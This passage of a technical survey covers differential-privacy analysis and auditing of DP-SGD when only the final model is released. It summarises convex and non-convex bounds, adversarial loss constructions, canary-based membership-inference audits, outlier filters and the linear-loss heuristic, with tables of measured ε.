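*Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy* (Bok, Su and Altschuler, 2024) gives the first exact analysis for general strongly convex losses with full batches. The proof uses a third, imaginary run that starts at the same point as one of the real runs and moves a little toward the other at each step, meeting it at the end. The noise at each step hides this move. The proof can then bound the adversary's whole trade-off between false positives and false negatives, where earlier proofs used Rényi divergence and lost some precision in the conversion. For strongly convex losses, the result halves the earlier Rényi bounds. The technique also works for losses that are only convex, and for random or cyclic batches.

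### Noise in a few directions, or drawn only once

These proofs don't apply directly to training methods that don't add noise to a full gradient at each step. One such method, zeroth-order optimisation, estimates slopes from the loss alone, which saves memory when fine-tuning large language models. The trainer picks a random direction, compares each record's loss a small step forward and a small step backward along it, clips the estimated slope to a limit Δ, and averages over the records. If every update is public, adding noise along the chosen direction is enough, since a record can change the update only in that direction.

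In the hidden-state setting, the noise also has to cover differences left over from earlier steps, which may point in any direction. In addition, a step in random directions shrinks the distance between two runs only with high probability. Chien, Chen and Li (2026), in *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States*, therefore move along K perpendicular directions at each step and add some noise in all directions as well. They construct an intermediate run, as Bok and colleagues do, and add the probability that a step fails to contract as expected to δ. Their closed formula gives an ε of order

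(Δ/(ns)) · √(log(1/δ) · min(T, MRn√d/(KΔ))),

where s now sets the total noise, d is the number of parameters and R is the radius of the ball that contains them. It assumes smooth, strongly convex losses whose slope never exceeds Δ. With the total noise held fixed, more directions lower the level at which ε stops growing, a benefit that composition misses.

However, the formula requires a very large K. With a million parameters, 10,000 records, M = 10, m = 1, R = 0.5, Δ = 1 and δ = 10^-5, K must be nearly 19,000, and each direction requires two evaluations of the loss per record at every step. Chien and colleagues also give a bound that doesn't require strong convexity, but it must be computed numerically.

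*Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (Watkins and Arora, 2026) analyses a method that draws noise only once. Before training, the trainer draws a Gaussian vector z and adds the linear term ⟨z, θ⟩ to the loss. The trainer then runs ordinary gradient descent for N steps and releases only the last iterate.

This method is private only if the earlier iterates stay hidden. Every update contains the same noise z, so an adversary who sees two updates can subtract them to get an exact difference between gradients. The starting point also must not depend on z, because with some learning rates the two effects of z would cancel, leaving no noise in the final model.

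The proof shows that after enough steps, different values of z lead to different final models. The analyst can therefore work out which z would have produced a given final model under each of the two datasets. If training had reached the exact minimum, these two values of z would differ only by the difference between the datasets' gradients at that model, so z hides the record much as noise in a single Gaussian release would. Stopping after N steps adds a correction that shrinks geometrically with N.

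Watkins and Arora assume strong convexity, smoothness, a limit on how fast the curvature changes, and a generalised linear model, in which each record's loss depends on the parameters only through a weighted sum of the record's features. Regularised logistic regression meets all these conditions. For a million records and 10,000 features, they calculate that 1,500 steps give ε = 1 at δ = 10^-7, with noise five times the sensitivity of the average gradient. If a trainer instead published 1,500 gradients, each with fresh noise of that size, μ would be about 7.7. Their main theorem requires at least 1,319 steps in this example, although a more detailed calculation reduces that to 519.

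## Neural networks with only the final model released

The bounds for convex training depend on gradient steps never moving two runs further apart, which a neural network's non-convex loss doesn't guarantee. Clipping can be a problem even with a convex loss. Asoodeh and Diaz (2023), in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, repeat Altschuler and Talwar's warning that clipped gradients may not be the gradients of any convex loss.

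With full batches, linear losses show that the final model can leak as much as the transcript. Whether this also holds for random batches was an open question, because a linear loss then leaks less through the final model. For q = 0.01, σ = 1 and 10,000 steps, μ is about 1.0 for the final model and, by the formula for long runs, about 1.7 for the transcript. An adversary who sees the separate steps does better by giving more weight to the steps that seem to have used the record. A suitable non-convex loss can apply this weighting during training.

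### A loss that keeps a running score

*It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) constructs such a loss for a model with a single parameter θ. The learning rate and clipping norm are both 1, every ordinary record is the number 0, and the extra record is the number 1. DP-SGD's privacy proof places no conditions on the loss, so the loss can be as contrived as the dataset.

An adversary with the transcript can extract one measurement v from each update. As in the standard accounting, v follows N(0, σ²) without the extra record and a mixture of N(0, σ²) and N(1, σ²) with it. The logarithm of the ratio between the two densities is

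ℓ(v) = log(1 − q + q · e^{(2v−1)/(2σ²)}).

The best possible test adds up ℓ(v) over all the steps and answers "in" if the sum exceeds a threshold. Annamalai's loss makes DP-SGD compute this sum as it trains. The parameter's higher digits hold the sum so far, multiplied by 1,000, and its lower digits hold the latest measurement. Each step then works as follows:

1. Round θ to the nearest ten to get the stored score. The remainder is v.
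2. Compute ℓ(v), round it up to two decimals and multiply it by 1,000.
3. Subtract v from θ and add the new score.
4. Add fresh noise, plus 1 if the batch contains the extra record. This becomes the next measurement.

Suppose q = 0.1, σ = 1 and θ = 231.4. The stored score is 230, which stands for a sum of 0.23, and v is 1.4. Then ℓ(v) is about 0.136, which rounds up to 0.14 and adds 140 to the score. The new parameter is 370 plus the next measurement.

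This step moves θ by 138.6, but clipping limits the length of each record's gradient to 1, so the movement has to be the sum of many ordinary records' gradients. If the expected batch size is N, each of these gradients has length 138.6/N. The size of a random batch varies, so the total is reliably close to 138.6 only when N is very large. With N = 1,000, it would typically be off by about 4, which is enough to hide the effect being measured. Annamalai used a dataset of ten billion zeros, which reduces the error to about 0.004.

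After training, the adversary repeats the first two steps on the final parameter to recover the whole sum. Apart from rounding, this sum equals the score that an adversary with the transcript would compute, so hiding the iterates does not improve privacy.

Annamalai also audited the construction with 10,000 runs, using q = 0.1 for 100 steps and q = 0.01 for 1,024 steps. The ε estimated from the final parameter matched the proved ε at values of 1, 2, 4 and 10. The estimates have no confidence limits, so they are a check on the argument and not a separate proof.

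The loss is far from convex, and its gradient jumps wherever the rounding changes. In the example, θ = 234.9 leads to 2,440 before the next noise is added, while θ = 235.1 leads to 140. Storing a score also requires the parameter to have a range of thousands when the noise has a standard deviation of only 1.

### Storing each step in its own parameter

In concurrent work, Steinke and colleagues store the history across many parameters instead of many digits. They add a regulariser to the loss. This penalty on the parameters doesn't depend on the data, so the trainer doesn't need to clip its gradient. At each step, the regulariser moves the first parameter's value into the second parameter, the second's into the third and so on, multiplying each value by a large constant. It then sets the first parameter to zero.

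The extra record's gradient changes only the first parameter, and all other records have zero gradients. Each step's result therefore ends up in its own parameter, and the multiplication keeps it well above the noise added later. If the constant is 10, the adversary can recover every step's measurement by dividing by the right power of 10, with noise at most 0.5% larger than in the transcript.

Every record's loss in this example is linear, so the regulariser is the only reason the convex proofs don't apply. It multiplies distances by 10 at every step, and the largest parameter grows to about 10^99 over 100 steps. No smooth function has a gradient that shifts values along in this way, so Steinke and colleagues allow the regulariser to be discontinuous.

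Steinke and colleagues also built a version that uses the ordinary records for storage instead of a regulariser. The model has one parameter for each training step. The ordinary records' gradients cancel the noise in parameters that are not yet in use. They also overwrite the previous step's parameter with a large positive or negative number, depending on whether it is above or below a threshold. The batches must be large enough that these gradients are not clipped. An audit of the final model over 100,000 runs matched the bound for the transcript. The researchers consider both examples highly artificial and unlikely to resemble real training.

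### Canary gradients in real networks

Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, audited ordinary networks trained on real data. Their adversary sees only the initial and final weights, but it knows the dataset and the contents of every batch. This removes the protection from random sampling and isolates the effect of hiding the intermediate weights. The adversary must choose its canary gradients before training starts. The learning rate, clipping norm and noise stay the same throughout, because an adversary who could set the learning rate to zero between insertions would trivially prevent those steps from obscuring the canaries.

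The canary is the single-parameter gradient from the 2023 audit by Nasr and colleagues. The adversary subtracts that parameter's initial value from its final value instead of testing every update.

In every CIFAR-10 experiment, the trainer inserts the canary 250 times with σ = 4, so the transcript has μ of about 4 (ε of about 24 at δ = 10^-5). Only the number of steps between insertions changes. The last column of the table gives the value that the final weights should yield if ordinary gradients do not change the canary's parameter.

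| Canary inserted | Training steps | μ, transcript | μ, final weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | 250 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Every 5 steps | 1,250 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Every 25 steps | 6,250 | 4.0 | 0.8 |

When the trainer inserted the canary at every step, the audits matched the bound for the transcript. This held for a convolutional network with 62,006 parameters and a ResNet with 11.2 million, at clipping norms of 1, 2 and 4. Each audit used 5,000 models trained with batches of 128 records. The adversary could pick the canary's parameter at random.

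Small models are harder to audit, because ordinary gradients disturb each parameter more. When Cebere and colleagues used a 68-parameter network on a housing dataset, with batches of 400, a randomly chosen parameter no longer gave a tight result. The audit became nearly tight again when the adversary first simulated the training and picked the parameter that moved least.

An older attack, which inserts a mislabelled image and measures the final model's error on it, gave much lower estimates. The length of that image's gradient varies during training and between architectures, and the error is only an indirect measure of the gradient's effect on the model.

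Cebere and colleagues conclude that hiding the iterates doesn't improve privacy for a record that takes part in every step. Their audits show this only for a gradient that never changes direction, unlike a typical record's. But they note that Feng and Tramèr found an architecture and starting weights for which one chosen input's gradient keeps nearly the same direction throughout training. A malicious supplier of pre-trained models could therefore cause the worst case using only a record.

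The estimates fell below the transcript's bound with insertions every 5 steps, and fell further with insertions every 25 steps. The steps between insertions add noise to the canary's parameter but no evidence of the insertion. The proof can't count that noise as added privacy, because an inserted gradient could also change the gradients of ordinary records at later steps, and those gradients could contain evidence of the insertion.

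### A loss that carries one gradient forward

To find out how much evidence later gradients can contain, Cebere and colleagues let the adversary design the loss as well. They use a model with one parameter and insert the canary only at the first step. After that step, the parameter follows N(C, σ²C²) with the canary and N(0, σ²C²) without it. The best threshold for telling these apart is the midpoint, C/2.

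From then on, every ordinary record's gradient has length C and pushes the parameter away from the threshold of C/2, upward if the parameter is above it and downward if it is below. Each step moves the parameter by C, plus noise with standard deviation σC/B, where B is the batch size. With B = 16 and σ = 1, the push is 16 times the noise's standard deviation, so a parameter that starts above the threshold almost never crosses it. The parameter's final position therefore still shows the result of the first step.

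They ran this process for up to 25 steps, with batch sizes from 1 to 16 and σ from 1 to 8. With B = 16, the audit stayed tight at every noise level. With small batches and high noise, the estimate dropped over the first few steps and then levelled off above zero. Noise can carry the parameter across the threshold early on, but rarely after the parameter has drifted far from it. In the convex case, by contrast, the privacy loss of a record used only once keeps falling toward zero.

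The small-batch results suggest that hiding the iterates offers some protection but don't prove it, because another loss might preserve more evidence. Cebere and colleagues compared their threshold with alternatives only for two-step runs.

They consider small batches practically important and note that Annamalai's construction overlooks them by assuming large batches. But at σ = 8, a batch of 16 was already enough to remove the protection from hiding the intermediate updates. The CIFAR-10 run that Agrawal and colleagues audited used batches of 4,096 with σ of about 2.6, well within the range where a worst-case loss function lets the final model reveal as much as the full set of updates.

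### Chosen starting weights

The adversaries described so far control gradients or the loss itself. The adversary in Annamalai and De Cristofaro's *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* has less control. It inserts one record, chooses the initial weights and measures the final model's error on that record. DP-SGD's guarantee holds for any initial weights, and people often start private training from a model someone else has published.

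The adversary first trains the weights without noise on other data of the same kind. The model therefore already fits the ordinary records when private training begins, so their gradients are short and interfere less with the gradient of the inserted record, a blank image. On MNIST, five epochs of this pre-training cut the average length of the clipped gradients at the first private step from 1.00 to 0.51.

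They trained small convolutional networks with full batches, for 100 steps on MNIST and 200 on CIFAR-10. Each audit used 200 models, and the table gives averages over five audits.

| Proved ε | MNIST, random start | MNIST, chosen start | CIFAR-10, random start | CIFAR-10, chosen start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 1.89 | 0.20 | 1.43 |
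| 10 | 3.41 | 6.48 | 0.69 | 4.96 |

These results are for what Annamalai and De Cristofaro call the full datasets, the half of each training set that they did not reserve for preparing the weights (30,000 images for MNIST and 25,000 for CIFAR-10). On samples of 1,000 records, the estimates at a proved ε of 10 rose to 7.21 for MNIST and 6.95 for CIFAR-10. Fewer ordinary records cause less interference, and this effect was larger on CIFAR-10.

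Part of the remaining gap is statistical. At δ = 10^-5, an ε of 10 corresponds to μ of about 2. For such an algorithm, an auditor who fixed the threshold in advance would typically certify an ε of only about 6 from 200 models, even with a perfect attack. Annamalai and De Cristofaro instead chose the threshold that gave the highest estimate on the same models, which raises their figures.

The estimates also depend on the clipping norm, C. With C = 10, few gradients reach the limit, so the noise is large compared with the record's actual contribution and the estimates fall. The model is also less accurate. On MNIST with ε = 1, accuracy was 85.6% with C = 10 and 97.2% with C = 1.

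The audits came closest to the proved value when private training changed only the last layer of a pre-trained network. At a proved ε of 10, the paper's detailed results give estimates of 9.33 with chosen starting weights and 9.19 with random ones, though its introduction gives 8.30 and 7.69. Training one layer on fixed features is a convex problem, but the convex bounds improve on composition only after long training, and these runs lasted only 25 steps.

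All of these audits used full batches. Annamalai and De Cristofaro leave open whether a real record can come close to the bound when the batches are random.

### Bounds without convexity

A trainer can limit the leakage of any loss by confining the parameters. Suppose that after each step the trainer moves them back into a convex set of diameter D. Just before the last noise, two runs are then at most D + 2ηC apart, whatever happened earlier. If the noise in each parameter has standard deviation w, it ensures that

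μ ≤ (D + 2ηC)/w.

None of the counterexamples confines the parameters in this way. They need the room to store the history, as the following comparison shows.

| Construction | What drives runs apart | Is the gradient continuous? | Range of the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annamalai | Ordinary records' gradients add the score | No, it jumps at rounding points | Large enough for the whole score |
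| Steinke and colleagues, with regulariser | The regulariser multiplies old values | The update is continuous, but the regulariser isn't | Grows exponentially with the steps |
| Steinke and colleagues, without regulariser | Ordinary records' gradients overwrite old values | No, it jumps at a threshold | Large compared with the noise |
| Cebere and colleagues | Ordinary records' gradients push away from C/2 | No, but rescaling can remove the jump | Grows by up to C per step |

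The bound from the last step alone is usually weak, because D is much larger than the noise in one step. Asoodeh and Diaz improve it for random batches without assuming a convex or smooth loss. They fix ε and follow δ from step to step. Let h be the δ that the last-step bound gives for this ε. If the batch leaves out the differing record, the new noise multiplies the current δ by at most h. If the batch includes the record, which has probability q, they allow for complete exposure before the noise and at most h after it. Together,

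δ_{t+1} ≤ (1 − q)h · δ_t + qh.

This levels off at qh/(1 − (1 − q)h) as training continues. With full batches, q is 1 and this limit equals the last-step bound.

In one of their examples, D = 3, C = 2, η = 0.01, w = 1 and q = 0.001. At δ = 10^-5, ε levels off at about 11, compared with 17 from the last step alone. However, the noise in every parameter is 50 times the longest step the gradients can cause. Even with one record per batch, composition would give a smaller ε for almost three billion steps. Their bound is so much larger because they count a record as fully exposed whenever the batch includes it, however short its gradient is.

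They also consider a version that shrinks the weights slightly at each step instead of confining them. It is unclear whether the bound levels off in this version.

Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, adapt the argument that Altschuler and Talwar used for convex losses. They keep the bounded set but allow gradient steps to push runs apart at a limited rate. If the loss is M-smooth, one step multiplies the distance between two runs by at most c = 1 + ηM. With the earlier notation, in which s is the standard deviation of the noise in the average gradient, hiding a starting distance of D over R steps costs

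αD²/(2η²s² · (c^-2 + c^-4 + … + c^-2R)).

In the convex case, c is 1, so the sum in the denominator is R and every further step improves the privacy guarantee. If c is greater than 1, the sum never exceeds 1/(c² − 1), because each step enlarges any difference the noise has not yet masked.

The earlier convex example used L = 1, D = 1, η = 0.1 and 10,000 records. With the same values and a non-convex loss with M = 1, c is 1.1 and the sum stays below 4.8, so later steps, however many, hide an old difference no better than five steps would in the convex case. With full batches, the bound levels off at the value that composition reaches after about 500 million steps, compared with 200,000 for a convex loss. This is still about a fifth of the Rényi loss that the last step's noise would give for a distance of D.

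Smoothness isn't essential to their proof. It is enough for the gradients to be Hölder continuous, meaning that

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ H‖x − y‖^λ

for some constant H and some λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 1 gives smoothness. A smaller λ allows the gradient to change very steeply at a point but never to jump. Chien and Li explain that Annamalai's result doesn't contradict theirs because it lacks this continuity. Continuity alone would not rescue the bound in practice, though. Someone could replace each jump in a counterexample by a very steep slope, which satisfies the condition with an enormous H and makes the bound correspondingly weak.

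For real networks, the difficulty is finding a valid H. Chien and Li estimated it for a small two-layer network, but they don't claim that neural networks satisfy the condition in general. They expect the constants to be large when a proof treats all of a network's weights as one vector, and suggest analysing each layer separately.

### Training with auxiliary models

Another option is to change the algorithm so that the published model is easier to analyse. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Neural Network Training Under the Hidden State Assumption*, train several auxiliary copies of a network alongside the one they publish. In every round, each copy starts from the published model's current weights and trains on its own share of the batch. They then clip the resulting changes, move the published model toward the copies and add noise only to this update.

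While the copies are fixed, the published model minimises a convex function that measures its distance from them. The network's non-convex loss affects the model only through the clipped changes in the copies. Chen and colleagues prove that the final model's privacy loss can level off at a constant, and they report higher accuracy than DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their result doesn't conflict with the counterexamples for DP-SGD because it concerns a different training rule.

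The method depends heavily on secrecy. If the iterates of a DP-SGD run leak, the bound for the transcript still holds. But the auxiliary copies contain no noise of their own from the round in which they train, so anyone who obtained a copy and its starting weights could see the exact effect of its share of the batch.

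## Estimates of typical leakage from a final model

For ordinary neural networks, no theorem gives a usefully tighter bound for an adversary who sees only the final weights than for one who sees the whole transcript. But the known examples in which the final weights leak as much as the transcript are highly contrived. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate what a typical final model leaks, either by calculating ε under a simplifying assumption or by attacking trained models.

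### The linear-loss heuristic

Steinke and colleagues suggest calculating ε as if every record's loss were linear. The final weights are then just the starting weights plus a sum of fixed gradients and noise. An adversary who knows the other records' contributions can subtract them and measure the rest along the direction of the target record's gradient. In units of C, the result follows

- N(0, σ²T) if the record is absent,
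- Binomial(T, q) + N(0, σ²T) if it is present.

The number of steps in which the record takes part follows a Binomial(T, q) distribution. In the earlier example with q = 0.01, σ = 1 and 10,000 steps, this number averages 100 and the noise has a standard deviation of 100, which gives the μ of about 1. A privacy accountant converts the pair of distributions into ε.

This value is exact for linear losses. The proof assumes the adversary knows which other records were in each batch, which can only help the adversary. That knowledge gives no advantage when all the other records have zero gradients, so no smaller value would be valid.

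For a neural network, the value is only a guess, because a real record's gradient changes as the parameters move, and a record used in one step can alter every other record's gradient in later steps. Steinke and colleagues chose linear losses because the strongest known audits use canaries whose gradients stay constant and don't depend on other records.

The heuristic ε is never larger than the standard ε. The gap widens as σ falls, because with less noise an adversary who sees each step can more easily tell which steps used the record. For long runs with independently drawn batches, μ for the transcript is about 1.07 times the heuristic value at σ = 2 and about 3.7 times at σ = 0.5.

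### How the heuristic compares with audits

Steinke and colleagues first audited the case the heuristic describes, with a constant canary gradient and zero gradients for all other records. Across 100,000 runs with the canary and 100,000 without it, the estimates were close to the heuristic's except when there were very few steps.

They then trained 512 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 for each case. Gradient canaries gave estimates well below the heuristic when the other records were real images. Mislabelled images gave higher estimates than gradient canaries, the reverse of the order found in earlier audits where the adversary could see every update.

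They also fine-tuned Gemma 2, a language model from Google, on a set of conversations. The canaries were tokens that never occur in the conversations, and the adversary measured how far the model's stored vectors for those tokens had moved. In both experiments, they varied the batch size, kept the number of epochs fixed, and set the noise to give a similar heuristic ε each time.

| Model | Batch size | Standard ε | Heuristic ε | Measured ε | Model quality |
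|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 8 | 6.34 | 1.7 | 79.5% accuracy |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 | 79.9% accuracy |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 | 78.2% accuracy |
| Gemma 2 | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 | perplexity 24.3 |
| Gemma 2 | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 | perplexity 24.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 | perplexity 24.8 |

(Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better.)

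Changing the batch size had little effect on the measured leakage or the quality of the models, but it more than tripled the standard ε for Gemma 2. Steinke and colleagues conclude that private training may not need the large batches that practitioners now prefer.

That conclusion depends on the attack being good enough to detect a difference, since a weak attack could return similar values for models that leak different amounts. The measured values are all far below the heuristic, and the limited number of models explains only a small part of the gap. For an algorithm with ε = 6.34, a perfect attack on 512 models of each kind would typically certify about 5, compared with the measured 1.7. The small batches also have a definite drawback, because if the iterates of the last Gemma 2 run leaked, the remaining guarantee would be ε = 26 instead of 8.

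### Where the heuristic is too low

The heuristic isn't an upper bound even for convex training. Steinke and colleagues add a quadratic regulariser to a linear loss, so each step halves the parameter before adding the new gradient and noise. With three steps, q = 0.1, σ = 1 and δ = 10^-6, the heuristic gives ε = 2.222, but the true value is at least 2.274.

Halving the parameter weakens old noise as well as old gradients, which helps the adversary if the record was used recently. A record used in only the last two steps shifts the result by 1.31 standard deviations with halving and by 1.15 without it. But across a range of settings, ε with the regulariser was at most 3% above the heuristic and usually below it. Constructions that store the whole run in the final weights exceed the heuristic by much more.

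### Removing the records that stand out

An audit can also return a low value because the training algorithm removes the canary. In August 2026, Modi and colleagues added a filter to DP-SGD that does this. It scores each record, for instance by the largest entry of its gradient, and drops the few highest-scoring records in each class after every epoch.

The proved bound still holds after this filtering, even though one person's record can change whether the filter drops someone else's. Suppose dataset D has records with scores 9, 7, 5 and 3, and D′ has the same records plus one with score 8. If the filter drops the top two from each, D keeps 5 and 3, while D′ loses the added record and keeps 7, 5 and 3. The filtered datasets still differ by exactly one record, the one with score 7.

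Modi and colleagues prove that this always happens if a record's score depends only on that record and on the noisy parameters. Once the earlier outputs are fixed, a record has the same score in both datasets, so removing the same number of top-scoring records from each can't increase the number of records by which they differ. A score based on the average gradient of all records wouldn't have this property, because one record could change every other record's score.

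The bound for the next step of DP-SGD applies to any pair of neighbouring datasets, so it still holds when the difference has passed to another record, and composition then works as usual. In Feldman and Zrnic's filter, by contrast, a record's removal can't depend on other records. The proof by Modi and colleagues also requires an algorithm that treats records the same regardless of their order, which excludes DP-FTRL.

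The audits tested small networks with a proved ε of 10 against an adversary who inserts one record, the canary, and sees only the final model. Each audit used 200 models trained with the canary and 200 trained without it.

| Canary | MNIST, no filter | MNIST, filter | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image altered to produce a chosen wrong label | 3.03 | 0 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
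| Mislabelled image | 2.45 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Image along the direction in which the data vary least | 3.46 | 0 | 2.93 | 0 |

The filter dropped 8.3% of the MNIST records and 10% of the CIFAR-10 records over the whole run, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in these tests. In a wider set of tests with other canaries, the estimate rose slightly in three cases, perhaps by chance.

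Modi and colleagues also designed a canary to evade the filter by adjusting an image so that its gradient stayed below the cut-off. At best, this delayed its removal from about epoch 6 to epoch 17 of 100. The adjusted image was also a weaker canary, with an estimate of 1.96 without the filter, compared with 2.45 for the original.

The filter protects unusual people partly by leaving their data out of training. In a version of the coloured-digit test where the minority made up 0.5% of each class, the filter removed every minority image and about 1% of the majority images. Accuracy for the minority fell as a result. When the minority made up 25%, the filter removed about 4% of minority images and 1% of majority images.

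### Gradient canaries against the filter

An adversary who can insert gradients can defeat the filter. In the earlier test with 500 identical canaries, the adversary first observed gradient lengths in a separate training run, then made the canaries just small enough to escape removal. The exact estimate was ε = 27.26 with and without the filter.

This is a group-privacy figure, because the two datasets differ by 500 records. It is consistent with the proved ε of 10 for one record, and dividing it by 500 wouldn't give a valid one-record figure. By the Gaussian formula, an attack that makes no mistakes on 200 models of each kind certifies an ε of about 27. The audit had probably reached this ceiling in both cases, so the result doesn't show that the filter left the group's leakage exactly unchanged.

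In a second attack, the filter increased the leakage. The adversary inserted 500 canaries with gradients of length 1 and 600 with gradients of length 5/6 in the opposite direction. The two groups cancel if all the canaries take part. The filter removed the first group because its gradients were longer, so nothing cancelled the second group's gradients. The group ε was 4.43 without the filter and 27.26 with it.

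Modi and colleagues could not reproduce this attack by inserting records, because they couldn't control the lengths of the resulting gradients throughout training. Only about 1% of the canaries were consistently removed. A trainer who computes all the gradients can rule out direct insertion of gradients, but one failed attempt doesn't prove that no set of records would work.

### Estimates rise as attacks improve

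In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) show how much an estimate depends on the choice of canary. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on emails from the energy company Enron. They made canaries by asking a language model to write similar emails at a high temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random. These emails are unusual enough to stand out but regular enough for the fine-tuned model to memorise. Completely random tokens often worked worse, especially when fine-tuning changed only a small number of parameters.

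One test used DP-SGD with a noise multiplier of only 1/256. The proved μ was about 13,000, or about 570 if each record took part in only five steps. Yet only the high-temperature canaries gave estimates of μ above 1.35, the level at which an attack with a false-positive rate of 25% catches 75% of members. None of the older kinds of canary did, including real emails and invented personal details. An auditor using those might have judged this tiny amount of noise to be enough.

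Mitchell and colleagues also improved the attack for cases where a company releases only synthetic text written by the fine-tuned model. An earlier attack counted pairs of adjacent tokens in the synthetic text and used the counts to estimate each canary's probability. The new attack trains a second language model on the synthetic text and tests how well that model predicts the canaries. The following estimates of μ are for models trained without privacy noise, with each canary repeated ten times.

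| Canary | Token-pair attack | Language-model attack |
|---|---|---|
| Real emails | 0.23 | 1.45 |
| Random tokens | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Generated emails, temperature 2 | 0.16 | 2.50 |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the new attack caught 32.7% of the generated emails in the last row, while the older one caught 1.5%. Mitchell and colleagues report the highest μ reached while the second model trained, which makes the new attack look somewhat stronger but could hardly explain such a large difference.

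When an audit puts many canaries into a single training run, the canaries can interfere with each other. If two are similar, training on one also lowers the model's error on the other, which makes it harder to tell whether the second was included. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, calculate this effect for least-squares regression. Including a canary with features x₁ changes the error on one with features x₂ by a multiple of x₁ᵀK⁻¹x₂, where K = XᵀX and X is the matrix of training features. The two canaries don't interfere if this product is zero.

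For neural networks, the canaries start as training images that each strongly affect the model's error on that image but barely affect its error on the others. The images are then adjusted to be easier to detect, while the network's internal representations of them are kept close to perpendicular. For models trained on CIFAR-10 without privacy noise, making the canaries closer to perpendicular raised the true-positive rate from 11% to 31% at a false-positive rate of 5%.

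The estimates were much lower with DP-SGD. The table gives estimates of ε averaged over 15 runs. The metagradient canaries come from an earlier method that retrains the model each time it adjusts the canaries.

| Proved ε | Random images | Mislabelled images | Metagradient canaries | New canaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

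At a proved ε of 10, the best canaries gave an estimate more than four times as high as random images did. The results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38 for the new canaries at that level, so the table doesn't show that they beat the metagradient ones. The main advantage of the new canaries is that they are faster to make, taking 1.2 hours on CIFAR-10 compared with about 100 hours for the metagradient ones.

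An audit that uses one training run also reveals less than an audit that uses many. In tests without privacy noise, an audit with 1,288 training runs caught 72% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, while the one-run audit caught 31%. The larger audit took about 170 GPU hours, compared with 1.3 for the one-run audit.

### Averages over records

Averaging an attack's success over all records can give a misleadingly low figure even when the attack is strong, as Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr argued in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses Are Misleading* (2024). Suppose an attack identifies ten of 1,000 members with certainty and can only guess about the other 990. Its overall accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members is about 50.5%, which looks like chance even though the attack fully exposes ten people's membership.

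They propose measuring leakage on the records most at risk, with an attack adapted to the defence. Modi and colleagues repeated their test of HAMP, a defence with no proved privacy guarantee. HAMP trains the model to be less confident, then replaces its confidence scores with scores obtained from random images while keeping the predicted label the same. An attack that relies on confidence scores therefore reveals little.

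The adapted attack uses only labels. It shifts and flips each image in 18 ways and checks how often the model still gives the label used in training. On 500 mislabelled images, it caught 28.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% when the defence was HAMP without privacy noise. It caught 0.95% when Modi and colleagues used their filter instead, also without privacy noise.

### Two readings of a low estimate

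Suppose the proved ε is 10 and the best audit of the final model gives 1. Either the proof overstates what this adversary can learn, or the adversary could learn more with a better attack, or both. The audit alone isn't enough to determine how much each contributes to the gap.

There is good evidence that the proven bound often overstates the final model's leakage. For linear losses with random batches, the final model provably leaks less than the transcript. Privacy noise also defeats attacks that work very well without it. When Dagréou and colleagues trained a network without noise, data augmentation or weight averaging, their attack identified every mislabelled image included in training, at a false-positive rate of 5%. With DP-SGD at ε = 10, it identified 6.5%, close to the 5% expected by chance. Because the same attack can detect strong leakage, this result is evidence that the DP-SGD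 model leaked much less.

Better canaries and attacks have repeatedly raised leakage estimates for the same kind of training. Small samples can also hide leakage. If an audit trains 200 models with a canary and 200 without it, and the attack correctly flags ten of the first group and wrongly flags one of the second, the estimated ε is ln 10, or about 2.3. After accounting for sampling error, however, the lower bound on ε is zero. A reported lower bound of zero therefore means only that the audit did not prove leakage.

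An estimate is still useful for finding problems. A high value is a reason not to release a model. Trainers can use the linear-loss heuristic to compare settings before training, and audits to choose between algorithms with the same proved bound. Researchers can use the gap between the proved bound and the audit result to decide where to look for a better proof or attack. Modi and colleagues propose making low measured leakage an explicit goal of algorithm design, while recognizing that new attacks will keep changing the measurement.

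If designers adjust an algorithm until it withstands a known set of attacks, that result is weaker evidence that it will withstand others, as HAMP's developers found. Mitchell and colleagues call a low audit result necessary but often insufficient, and also recommend formal methods such as DP-SGD. A released model can't be recalled, so its privacy has to withstand future attacks too.

Estimates of typical leakage are most dangerous when a trainer uses them to justify adding less noise. Hyland and Tople proposed counting the randomness of ordinary training toward the noise needed for privacy in *An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2019). Using a proven limit on how far one record can move the final weights, they estimated that this randomness alone gave an ε between 3.95 and 23.10 for logistic regression on four datasets. When they replaced that limit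 with the largest movement seen in their experiments, ε was between 1.25 and 4.22. The lower figures allow a trainer to add less noise, but a record that wasn't in the experiments could move the weights further, and the noise would then be too small to hide it.
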